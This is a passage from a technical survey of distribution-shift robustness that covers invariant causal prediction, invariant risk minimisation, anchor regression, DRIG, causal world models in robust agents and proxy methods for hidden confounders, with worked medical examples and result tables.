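In medicine, the attribute often influences the disease. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health*, presented at a 2023 workshop, Blaas, Miller and colleagues argued that enforcing independence is then undesirable. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) give the example of body mass index, which can contribute to a thickening of the heart muscle and also affects the electrocardiogram (ECG) used to diagnose it. They prove that if only the distribution of such an attribute changes, the probability of disease given both the test and the attribute stays the same, while the probability given the test alone generally changes.

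The original ward example has this structure, because its graph has an arrow from the ward to pneumonia. If the lung shadow is added to the graph, a classifier that uses only the shadow satisfies separation, because the ward affects the shadow only through pneumonia. The classifier is not counterfactually invariant to the ward, since a different ward could change whether the patient has pneumonia, and so whether there is a shadow. It gives patients with a shadow an 89% probability of pneumonia, which is correct in the original hospital. In hospital B, where only a tenth of the patients are in the emergency ward, the correct figure is 74%. A classifier that also uses the ward gives 97% for emergency patients with a shadow and 67% for other patients with a shadow, and both figures are correct in both hospitals.

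In one simulation by Blaas and colleagues, the test result had opposite implications for patients with and without the attribute. A predictor that used only the test did worse than guessing once the share of patients with the attribute rose from 40% to more than 80%, and the method of Makar, Packer and colleagues was not robust either. Including the attribute solved the problem. In another simulation, including it made almost no difference, and when the association was spurious, it could make the predictor less robust.

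Using 21,837 real ECG recordings, Blaas and colleagues changed the test set so that 90% of its recordings came from patients over 74, up from 25%. Adding age to the model improved its diagnoses only slightly, and not for every type of heart problem.

This objection does not contradict the theorems of Veitch and colleagues, because the two groups make different assumptions about what changes. Veitch and colleagues fix the overall rate of disease and let its link with the attribute vary, whereas Blaas and colleagues fix the rate of disease at each level of the attribute and let the mix of patients vary. If the attribute is age, someone with diagnoses from the new hospital can check Blaas and colleagues' assumption by measuring the rate of disease in each age group.

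Many attributes are probably only partly spurious. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* assumes that performance differences between patient groups may combine biological effects with shortcuts. Its method therefore varies how strongly a model encodes the attribute and checks whether fairness changes consistently with it, instead of treating every effect as spurious. Using health records and dermatology, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues showed that clinically plausible shifts affect several parts of the data-generating process at once, so a new hospital may satisfy neither group's assumptions.

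## The worst case over a set of interventions

A new hospital may differ from the training hospitals in several ways at once, so developers may be unable to name a single attribute for a system to ignore. They can instead describe the whole range of changes the system may meet and minimise its worst-case risk over that range. If R_e(f) is the expected error of a predictor f in environment e, and F is the set of environments, this risk is

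max R_e(f) over all e in F.

Under this definition, the most robust predictor is the minimax optimal one. F might include changes of any size, as with unstable edges, or only small ones. The choice matters because the best predictor for small changes can do poorly under large ones.

### A regression with a hidden confounder

A regression with one input is enough to show this. Suppose that salt intake (A) raises blood pressure (X), which strains the heart (Y). An unrecorded kidney disease (H) raises blood pressure and also strains the heart directly. With N for noise, let

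- X = A + H
- Y = X + H + N

where A, H and N are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The medical reading is only an illustration.

Raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Ordinary regression, which predicts Y as b × X, gives b = 1.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the confounder, since people with high blood pressure are more likely to have the kidney disease.

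Now suppose that salt intake varies more in another region, where A has variance s. The prediction error is

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H + N,

so the expected squared error is

(1 − b)² s + (2 − b)² + 1.

| Coefficient b | s = 0 | s = 1 (training) | s = 3 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 11.00 |
| 1.5 (ordinary regression) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.75 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.63 | 1.75 | 2.19 |
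| 1 (causal) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error in every region, but it beats ordinary regression only when s exceeds 3. For a known s, the best coefficient is (s + 2)/(s + 1). This coefficient also minimizes the worst-case error over all regions with a variance of at most s, because the error of every coefficient except 1 grows with s. A developer who expects the variance to triple at most should therefore use 1.25, which has a worst-case error of 1.75 over that range, compared with 2 for the causal coefficient. The best coefficient approaches 1 as the range widens, but equals 1 only if the range is unbounded.

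### Why unlimited changes favour causal parents

Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the general result for linear models. Suppose environments can change the distribution of the inputs in any way, but cannot act on the target directly or alter how the inputs produce it. Then the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case risk. Any other coefficients leave a weighted sum of the inputs in the prediction error, and an intervention can make that sum arbitrarily large. The causal coefficients leave only the target's own noise, which the interventions do not change.

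The result also covers inputs that are effects of the target. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

When σ² is 10, a regression on both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 and X₁ a weight of 0.09. When σ² is 20, the weight on X₂ rises to 0.95. X₂, the effect of Y, is the better predictor in both environments. But another environment might set X₂ to a million regardless of Y, and any predictor that gives X₂ some weight would then be very inaccurate. A regression on X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in every environment.

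This is a pessimistic way to choose inputs. The shadow that pneumonia causes on the lung is an effect, like X₂, and the argument for discarding it depends on the possibility that some hospital's images show shadows unrelated to the patients' lungs. Most developers would leave such a hospital out of F, and the causal parents would then no longer be guaranteed to be the best inputs for the worst case.

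### Invariant causal prediction

To use the causal parents, a developer first has to find them. Bühlmann developed a method for this, invariant causal prediction, with Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen in 2016. It requires data from several labelled environments but no causal graph, and has three steps:

1. Take a subset of the inputs and test whether the distribution of the target given that subset is the same in every training environment.
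2. Repeat the test for every other subset, including the empty one.
3. Report only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported input is a causal parent. This is because the full set of parents is invariant, so the test rejects it at most 5% of the time. When the test accepts that set, the overlap in step 3 can contain only parents.

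In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, suppose that the environments differ in the distribution of X₁ and in how Y produces X₂, while the noise in Y stays the same. Only the subset {X₁} passes, and the method correctly returns X₁. If the environments differ only in how Y produces X₂, then Y has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty subset passes as well. The overlap between the passing subsets is then empty, and the method returns nothing. That result is safe, but it leaves the developer without a predictor. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, the method tended to reject most of the true causes.

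The method can also require a lot of computation, because 20 inputs have more than a million subsets and in the worst case it has to test them all. The guarantee also assumes that no hidden variable confounds the inputs and the target. Suppose a developer has blood pressure data from two regions, with s = 1 and s = 3, but no record of salt intake. The regression slope is 1.5 in one region and 1.25 in the other, so {X} fails the test. The variance of Y is 6 in one region and 8 in the other, so the empty subset fails too, and no subset passes even though blood pressure is a cause of heart strain.

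### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing subsets makes little sense for images, since no subset of pixels causes the label. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning a representation of the image and requiring that representation to be invariant. In their example, 80% of the cows in one environment and 90% in another stand on green pasture. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled pictures would use the pasture as a clue. The difference between the two percentages is a sign that the pasture is unreliable, but pooling the data discards this information.

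Their method, invariant risk minimisation, splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The ideal version minimises total training error over Φ and w, provided that w is the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment. With the usual error measures, this means that the same feature values must imply the same expected label in each of those environments.

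The condition is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. They let Φ produce the prediction itself and reduced w to a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies the output. Training then minimises the sum over environments of

R_e(Φ) + λ × (the slope of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

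If slightly larger or smaller outputs would reduce the error in some environment, the slope there is nonzero and the penalty applies. The penalty has weight λ, and λ = 0 gives empirical risk minimisation.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments guarantees invariance across all environments if the target depends on some hidden features plus independent noise and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. With d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent features, the theorem requires at least d − r + d/r environments, or 100 environments for 100 inputs and 10 features. They called this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They had no comparable theorem for non-linear models.

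The theorem does not cover the blood pressure example because the hidden disease makes the noise depend on X. The best multiple of X is 1.5 in one region and 1.25 in the other, so the only linear predictor that satisfies the ideal condition in both is b = 0, which ignores blood pressure. Its error in the first region is 6, compared with 1.5 for ordinary regression. Requiring exact invariance can therefore greatly increase prediction error when there is a hidden confounder, even one that does not change.

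### How invariant risk minimisation fails

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found that the method can fail even without such a confounder. In their model, each image depends on invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They assumed unlimited data from each training environment, so the failures do not come from small samples.

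In the linear case, the method is sure to find the right predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. For example, suppose that the size and brightness of a printed label on an X-ray both correlate with pneumonia. On images with pneumonia, their average values are 3 and 1 at the first hospital, and 1 and 3 at the second. On images without pneumonia, the averages are the negatives of these. Each feature predicts pneumonia better at one hospital than at the other, so the method should reject both. But at both hospitals, their sum averages 4 on images with pneumonia and −4 on images without it. If the features are equally noisy, a given sum implies the same probability of pneumonia at each hospital, so a predictor that uses the sum satisfies the invariance condition.

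Such a predictor also has a lower training error than one that uses only the lungs, so the method selects it. At a third hospital with plain labels, the sum is not predictive. Adding that hospital to the training data would reveal the problem, because there would then be three environments and only two environmental features. But real images may have thousands of such features, and few developers have data from that many hospitals.

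For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features when an image's environmental features have values typical of the training data. Otherwise, it predicts as an ordinarily trained model would. Nearly all the training images have typical values, so the penalty is tiny. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, nearly every image has atypical values. If the environmental correlations have also reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time or more.

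This proves that a bad predictor can score almost perfectly on the method's objective. It does not prove that training will produce that predictor, which depends on the network and the training procedure. But the objective does little to prevent this, and distinguishing the bad predictor from the right one could take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues extended their results to several related methods, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

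The penalty has its own problems. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, 2021) showed that the practical version can miss invariances that the ideal version would find, even in very simple problems close to those that motivated the method, and can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. They also found it extremely sensitive to random variation in the training sample.

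### Anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives up exact invariance and aims to protect against shifts of limited size. The method needs an anchor, a recorded variable that may influence the others but that none of them influences. It could be the hospital, the year or the laboratory batch. The developer needs the anchor during training but not when making predictions.

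The method splits the prediction error into the part that a linear regression on the anchor can predict and the remainder. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise

E[(remainder)²] + γ × E[(part predictable from the anchor)²].

If the anchor is the hospital, the predictable part is the average error at each hospital. A large γ therefore penalises a model whose predictions are systematically too high at one hospital and too low at another. Fitting the model only requires multiplying by √γ the part of each variable that the anchor predicts, then running an ordinary regression.

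In the blood pressure example, salt intake can serve as the anchor. The error is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H + N, and only the first term is predictable from A, so the method minimises

γ(1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + 1.

This is the earlier formula for the risk, with γ in place of s. Using data from a region where salt intake has variance 1, anchor regression finds the best coefficient for a region where it has variance γ. Familiar methods appear at particular values of γ:

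| γ | Coefficient | Equivalent method | Minimax optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Partialling out the anchor | s = 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | Ordinary regression | s up to 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | None | s up to 3 |
| Infinity | 1 | Instrumental variables | Any s |

Partialling out removes everything the anchor explains before fitting the model, which makes sense if salt intake will not vary. Instrumental variables regression instead uses only the variation that the anchor explains. An extra unit of salt raises both blood pressure and heart strain by one unit, so the causal coefficient is their ratio, 1. This method works only if salt affects the heart solely through blood pressure and is unrelated to the hidden disease.

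Anchor regression does not need that assumption. Rothenhäusler and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, its objective equals the worst expected squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

Here v lists how far an outside force moves each input, the target and each hidden variable, and M contains the anchor's direct effects on them. The symbol ⪯ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. With salt intake as the anchor, the condition is v² ≤ γ, so γ = 5 protects against moving everyone's blood pressure up or down by as much as 2.24 units. In general, the method protects against shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to a size set by γ. The guarantee holds even if the anchor directly influences the target or the hidden confounder, in which case the causal coefficient may be impossible to recover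 from the data.

No value of γ protects against shifts in other directions. If salt intake stays the same in a new region but the variance of the kidney disease rises from 1 to 4, the risk becomes (1 − b)² + 4(2 − b)² + 1, which is 2.25 for ordinary regression, 3.31 for anchor regression with γ = 3, and 5 for the causal coefficient. Raising γ increases the risk here because salt intake is the wrong anchor for this change. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression however far the hidden confounder shifts. The causal coefficient is optimal for unlimited shifts in the input, but it may not be when something else shifts.

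The model also assumes that shifts move the variables without changing how strongly they influence each other. If a new drug weakened the effect of blood pressure on the heart, the theorem would not apply.

### Using changes in variance

Anchor regression with environment labels uses the labels only to compare averages across environments. Suppose again that the developer has data from two regions, with s = 1 and s = 3, and knows each patient's region but not their salt intake. The average prediction error is zero in both regions for every b, so the penalty is always zero. The coefficient is therefore 1.33 for every positive γ, the same as in a regression on the pooled data.

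*Causality-oriented robustness*, by Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), presents a method that also uses differences in variance, called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It minimises

R_min + γ × Σ ω_e (R_e − R_min),

where R_min is the lowest risk in any training environment and the weights ω_e add up to 1. A coefficient incurs a penalty if its error is much larger in some environments than in the calmest one. With equal weights, the objective in the two-region example is

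(1 + γ)(1 − b)² + (2 − b)² + 1,

so DRIG protects against any variance of salt intake up to 1 + γ. With γ = 9, the coefficient is 1.09 and the protection extends to s = 10, far beyond either training region. Minimising the larger of the two regional errors, a common alternative, would give 1.25 and protect only up to s = 3.

The general guarantee covers all disturbances v for which

E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S₀ + γ × Σ ω_e (S_e − S₀).

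S_e is the matrix of average squares and cross-products of the noise in environment e, and S₀ is the same matrix for the least noisy environment. DRIG reduces to anchor regression when the environments differ only in their averages, but it usually protects in more directions when their variances also differ. With two environments, anchor regression gives extra protection in at most two directions, however many inputs there are, while DRIG can give it in every direction if the second environment disturbs every variable.

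DRIG's basic theory assumes a linear model and one environment whose noise is no larger than the others' in any direction, though Shen and colleagues also prove versions with a weaker condition on the noise. As γ grows without limit, DRIG recovers the causal coefficients if the environments disturb all the inputs enough and do not disturb the target or the hidden variables. If they also disturb the target, the coefficients are generally no longer causal, but the robustness guarantee still holds, so the predictor can still be optimal for a set of interventions.

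Users still have to choose γ, and they cannot tell from the training data how large future changes will be. Shen and colleagues suggest relying on expert knowledge or, where possible, using inputs from the new site, even unlabeled ones, to tune γ and the weights. They also tested DRIG on gene-expression and intensive care data.

### Do robust agents need a causal model?

The methods so far use causal ideas to make predictors robust. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) conversely asked whether a system that adapts well to many changes must have learned a causal model, even if nobody designed it to.

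They consider an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, which earns a reward that depends on the state of the world. A classifier is an agent in this sense, with the predicted label as its decision. The agent's regret is the difference between the expected reward of the best possible policy and that of its own. The theorem makes these main assumptions:

- The decision does not influence the variables that determine the reward. This holds for most classifiers but not for a robot that moves things around.
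- No single policy is best under every distribution of the variables.
- The agent learns which change has occurred and achieves low regret after every local intervention, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant or adding 2.

Under these assumptions, someone who knows the reward function and sees an optimal agent's policy after each intervention can reconstruct the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the reward, directly or indirectly. This includes variables the agent never observes. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the reward but never its average.

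The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. In the ward example, suppose an agent decides whether to treat patients without seeing anything about them. Treating a sick patient earns 1 point, treating a healthy one loses 1 point, and doing nothing earns 0, so the agent should treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above one half. The agent then learns that, with probability q, somebody has moved every patient to the emergency ward, and that otherwise somebody has made every patient healthy. The emergency ward has a pneumonia rate of 0.8, so the overall probability of pneumonia is 0.8q, and an optimal agent starts treating when q passes 0.625. An observer who sees the switch at 0.625 can recover the ward's pneumonia rate by calculating 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

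For the other ward, the observer has to change the alternative, because mixing in healthy patients cannot raise the probability to one half. Suppose somebody has moved every patient out of the emergency ward with probability q, and has otherwise made every patient sick. The overall probability of disease is now 0.2q + (1 − q), so the agent stops treating when q passes 0.625, which lets the observer work out the rate of 0.2. The two wards' rates differ, so the ward must influence the disease. If the disease determined the ward, moving patients would not change who was ill, and both rates would be 0.5. The agent's behaviour therefore distinguishes two graphs that produce the same table of patients. The full proof applies this step to one variable after another, working backwards from the reward.

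A second theorem allows for imperfect agents. Suppose the agent in the emergency ward example can have a regret of up to 0.1. It might then switch anywhere between q = 0.56 and q = 0.69. An observer who sees a switch at 0.625 knows only that the overall probability of pneumonia at that point is between 0.45 and 0.55, which puts the ward's rate between 0.72 and 0.88. The errors in the reconstructed model grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. A third theorem shows, conversely, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy after a known intervention.

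Low regret differs from low worst-case risk. In the blood pressure example, the causal coefficient has an error of 2 in every region, but its regret is 1/(s + 1), which is 0.5 in the training region. An agent with no regret would have to use the coefficient (s + 2)/(s + 1) in each region. Those coefficients approach 1 as s grows, so an observer could infer the causal effect from them. A predictor with a fixed coefficient does not provide this information, and the theorem does not imply that it contains a causal model.

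The conditions are also much stronger than any hospital would set, because the agent must be robust to interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. A pneumonia classifier that is robust only to a change of scanner need not encode much causal knowledge, although Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to still require some. The theorem also concerns the information in a policy, not how a network stores it, so an agent might satisfy the theorem without containing anything an engineer would recognise as a graph.

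The result also does not mean that training on many environments will produce a causal model. If several graphs are compatible with the training data, the agent cannot identify the right one and will fail after some of the interventions. For ordinary prediction, Richens and Everitt conclude that a system that adapts to known changes in both the inputs and the labels must have learned whether the label causes the inputs or the inputs cause the label. A single training distribution cannot determine this without further assumptions.

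A sequel, *General agents contain world models* (2025), covers agents whose actions change the state of the world, a case the first theorem excludes. It varies the agent's goals rather than the environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering a model of the environment from the agent's policy. The model is the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An optimal agent that considers only the immediate result of its actions does not need to learn these probabilities. The paper suggests that different abilities, such as adapting to new environments and pursuing new goals, require different amounts of causal knowledge. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends this work to decisions under uncertainty.

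## Confounders that are unobserved and change

Richens and Everitt assume that an agent learns which change has occurred. A pneumonia classifier in a new hospital usually has no such information, and the change may concern a variable that nobody recorded. Hospital B in the ward example differs from the original hospital only in its mix of patients. It is such a case if neither hospital records the ward.

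Let Z be a latent common cause of the input X and the target Y. The rules of probability give

P(Y given X) = Σ P(Y given X, Z = z) × P(Z = z given X),

where the sum runs over the values of Z. If only the distribution of Z changes, the first factor stays the same. The second does not, because P(Z = z given X) is proportional to P(X given Z = z) × P(Z = z). The best prediction is therefore an average whose weights depend on the mix of patients. The same argument with X and Y exchanged shows that P(X given Y) changes too.

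| | Original hospital | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in the emergency ward | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Share of images with the mark | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pneumonia given the mark | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia given no mark | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mark given pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Mark given no pneumonia | 0.26 | 0.12 |

The last four rows all differ between the hospitals, so this is neither covariate shift nor label shift, although no mechanism has changed.

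The usual corrections fail here. A developer who assumes covariate shift will keep giving marked images a 74% probability of pneumonia. One who assumes label shift will estimate hospital B's rate of pneumonia, q, from its share of marked images by solving 0.74q + 0.26(1 − q) = 0.18, which gives an impossible rate of −17%. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) derive the error of both corrections in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* and point out that collecting more data does not remove it.

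The label-shift calculation works if we apply it to the ward instead of the disease. Solving 0.9z + 0.1(1 − z) = 0.18 gives z = 0.1, the correct share of emergency patients. The developer then multiplies each ward's old probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A marked image had a 0.9 chance of coming from the emergency ward and a 0.1 chance of coming from elsewhere. The ratios are 0.2 and 1.8, so both products are 0.18. The two wards are therefore equally likely, and the probability of pneumonia is 0.5. This method requires ward records from the original hospital, but only unlabelled images from hospital B. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues suggest that it could be useful on its own when Z is a sensitive demographic category that developers can collect for training but not after deployment.

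### Why the input and the label are not enough

If the original hospital did not record the ward either, more than one account of the ward fits its data. In the account used so far, the mark appears on 90% of emergency images and 10% of others, and the pneumonia rate is 80% among emergency patients and 20% among others. In a second account, the mark appears on 80% of emergency images and 20% of others, and the pneumonia rates are 90% and 10%. Under both accounts, out of 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are 370 with the mark and pneumonia, 370 with neither, and 260 with only one of the two.

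The two accounts give different predictions for a new hospital where 26% of images carry the mark. On the original account, a fifth of the patients there are in the emergency ward, and 62% of those with marked images have pneumonia. On the other account, the figures are a tenth and 35%. Neither more records of X and Y from the original hospital nor more unlabelled images from the new one would show which account is correct.

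One more variable can show which account is right. Suppose the original hospital also recorded who arrived by ambulance, and 66% of the patients with marked images did. The original account then implies that 62% of the patients with pneumonia arrived by ambulance, while the other account implies 71%, and the hospital can check this figure. But this reasoning assumes that, within each ward, arriving by ambulance is independent of the image and the disease. Real patients call ambulances because they are ill, so a real hospital would need a better proxy.

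### Proxies, concepts and bridges

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a proxy and a "concept", a recorded variable that accounts for all of the dependence between input and label within each group. In their medical example, the input is a patient's raw health record, and the concept is a doctor's summary of whether an infection is present and how far it has spread. The proxy is the region where the patient lives, which gives some indication of income. The method requires both variables in the training data, but only unlabelled inputs from the deployment setting.

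For discrete data, they prove that a developer can recover every distribution involving Z, apart from the names of its values, which do not matter because the prediction sums over them. The main conditions are:

- only the distribution of Z changes;
- every value of Z in the deployment setting also occurs in the training data;
- the input and the proxy each have at least as many categories as Z;
- the groups differ in how the label depends on the concept.

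Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid reconstructing Z. They look for a "bridge", a function of the recorded variables whose average over the proxy equals the correct prediction. Suppose that ambulances bring in 70% of emergency patients and 30% of others. The bridge then needs a value h₁ for ambulance patients and h₀ for the rest such that

0.7h₁ + 0.3h₀ = 0.8 and 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₀ = 0.2,

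because 0.8 and 0.2 are the wards' pneumonia rates. The solution is h₁ = 1.25 and h₀ = −0.25. These are not probabilities, but their averages are.

The original hospital can find the same values without knowing the ward. Among its patients with marked images, 66% came by ambulance and 74% had pneumonia, so 0.66h₁ + 0.34h₀ = 0.74. The unmarked images give a second equation, 0.34h₁ + 0.66h₀ = 0.26. The solution is h₁ = 1.25 and h₀ = −0.25. In hospital B, half of the patients with marked images come by ambulance, so the predicted pneumonia rate among them is 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is correct.

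This works with one hospital because the mark is independent of pneumonia once the ward is known. If the image also showed the lungs, the bridge would have to vary with the image, and each hospital would supply one equation for two unknowns. Tsai and colleagues therefore require either a concept or labelled data from several sources, with at least as many sources as Z has values. For a continuous Z, they give an example in which no finite number of sources is enough, although their method still adapted usefully in experiments with two.

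They also need data on the proxy, and on the concept if they use one, from the deployment setting. The proxy has to relate to Z as it did before. If hospital B's ambulances brought in half as many patients from each ward (35% and 15%), the bridge would give marked images a 12.5% probability of pneumonia instead of 50%.

### Managing with one additional variable

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, set themselves a harder problem, with four conditions:

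- nobody observes Z during training;
- Z has a different distribution in use;
- inputs from the deployment setting are unavailable during training;
- the best prediction depends on the new distribution of Z.

The method uses one additional variable, a discrete proxy S, and needs it only in the training data. Data from several sources can replace the proxy, and only one of those sources needs labels.

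Their identification argument starts from the assumption that the proxy and the input are independent once Z is known, which gives

P(S given X) = Σ P(S given Z = z) × P(Z = z given X).

The developer can estimate the left side but has to split it into the two factors on the right. If each value of Z has a distinct effect on the proxy (formally, if the matrix of P(S given Z) has full rank), the developer can tell how many values Z has from the number of independent ways in which P(S given X) varies. Any two splits that fit the data are then linear transformations of each other. To choose between them, Prashant and colleagues assume that every value of Z has some inputs that clearly indicate it.

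With ambulances as the proxy, suppose that some kinds of image come only from the emergency ward and others never do. The ambulance share is 70% for the former and 30% for the latter, and all other kinds fall between these two. An image of a kind with a 60% share then has a 75% chance of coming from the emergency ward, because 60% is three quarters of the way from 30% to 70%. Without kinds of image that always or never come from the emergency ward, ambulance shares of 80% in that ward and 20% elsewhere would fit equally well, and the chance would be 67%.

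Suppose that, for each value of Z, at least one input makes that value's probability at least η, where η is above one half. The error in P(Z given X) is then at most of the order of (1 − η)/(2η − 1), which is zero when η = 1. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as inputs gain more features, provided that each feature adds information about Z. But when an input reveals Z completely, the average for P(Y given X) has only one term, so the prediction no longer depends on how common each value of Z is. If most inputs were like this, there would be little to correct, so the method helps most when a few inputs identify Z and many do not.

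The algorithm has two training stages and an adjustment in use:

1. An encoder turns each input into probabilities for the values of Z, and a table of P(S given Z) turns these into a prediction of the proxy. A penalty favours tables whose most uneven row is as even as possible, which selects 70% and 30% over 80% and 20%.
2. A set of "experts", one for each value of Z, learns to predict the label. The system averages their predictions using the encoder's probabilities. The experts share all layers of the network except the last.
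3. In use, the system compares the encoder's outputs on the new inputs with those on the training data, estimates how the distribution of Z has changed, and reweights the experts without retraining them.

Prashant and colleagues state a theorem that, when η = 1, the true table always has the lowest penalty. This cannot be quite right, because the penalty depends only on the most uneven row. If the true ambulance rates were 80% and 40%, rates of 80% and 30% would fit the same data and have the same penalty.

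The third step also requires data from the deployment setting, though only unlabelled inputs and only once the system is in use, so a hospital could not apply the correction to its first patient.

On synthetic data with two possible labels, ordinary training was right 48.4% of the time after the shift, the best competing method 52.3%, and the new method 89.6%. The label depended on the input very differently for each value of Z, so any single predictor was bound to struggle. The results on US census data were closer:

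| Task | Hidden variable | Ordinary training | Best competing method | Prashant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Disability | 0.670 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| Public health insurance | Age | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | 0.552 | 0.562 | 0.658 |
| Income | State | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Same address a year ago | State | 0.755 | 0.751 | 0.758 |

Prashant and colleagues created these shifts by resampling real records. In the first three tasks, a minority group made up 5% of the training data and 95% of the test data. The gains on employment and address are within the variation between runs. The commuting task, which had the largest gain, and the insurance task both used a synthetic proxy. The comparison included the method of Tsai and colleagues, which needs more variables than these tasks supplied, so Prashant and colleagues substituted random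 noise for the missing ones. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how that method performs when its requirements are met.

### Proxies that cannot tell the groups apart

A proxy may fail to distinguish some values of Z. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drones from several manufacturers. Build quality affects both a drone's measurements and its performance, but the inspector who estimates quality gives some manufacturers the same mark.

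They group the values of Z that the proxy cannot separate, and prove that the correct predictor can still be recovered if the training sources mix these groups in sufficiently different proportions. They also assume that the proxy reflects the differences in Z that matter for the outcome. If two wards had the same ambulance rate but different rates of pneumonia, moving patients between them would change the correct prediction without changing the proxy.

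Their method chooses which cases to ask an expert about and uses a few labels from the deployment setting. On synthetic data with a deliberately poor proxy and the largest of five shifts, its mean squared error was 0.222, compared with 0.279 for a baseline simply trained on a few labels from the deployment setting. The error was 0.411 for the older method of Tsai and colleagues and 0.473 for that of Prashant and colleagues. Both older methods did worse than the baseline at all five sizes of shift, but the method of Tsai and colleagues beat the baseline on some of the other datasets.

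### Preparing without data from the deployment setting

In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) ask what a developer can do before seeing any data from the new setting. They consider targets whose direct causes and effects are all unrecorded, with only proxies for them available. No set of proxies then gives fully stable predictions, so they aim to reduce "context sensitivity", which measures how much information the environment would still add about the target once the chosen features are known.

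Proxies for hidden causes of the target generally help, because knowing a cause blocks the influence of whatever shifted it, but proxies for hidden effects generally hurt. The shift acts directly on the effect, and using the effect as an input connects that shift to the target. Mazaheri and colleagues start with a few proxies of known type and classify the others by which proxies remain correlated among cases with the same label. When a proxy mixes both kinds of information, they train auxiliary models to extract the helpful part and use it as a feature.

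The guarantees depend on strong assumptions, including that no hidden cause or effect directly influences another. The COVID-19 pandemic had strongly affected the task of predicting income from US census data, and the technique improved these predictions in most of the states tested.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) uses one proxy in a linear model to guarantee protection against limited shifts in an unrecorded confounder, much as anchor regression does with a recorded anchor. The range of shifts it protects against is smaller than it would be if the confounder itself were recorded. That range also depends on how noisy the proxy is, which the developer cannot determine from the data, so the developer does not know exactly how large the range is.

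| Method | Additional training data | Data from the deployment setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Proxy and concept | Unlabelled inputs |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | Proxy and concept | Inputs, proxy and concept |
| Tsai and colleagues, without one | Proxy and several labelled sources | Inputs and proxy |
| Prashant and colleagues | Proxy, or several sources | Unlabelled inputs, once in use |
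| Rahiminasab and colleagues | Proxy and several labelled sources | Inputs, some proxies and a few labels |
| Mazaheri and colleagues | Several proxies, some of known type | None |
| *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* | One proxy | None |

### Confounding and lack of overlap

A system can also fail in a new setting because it meets cases unlike any in its training data. This lack of overlap needs a different remedy. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) separates the two problems with an example from imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert's actions.

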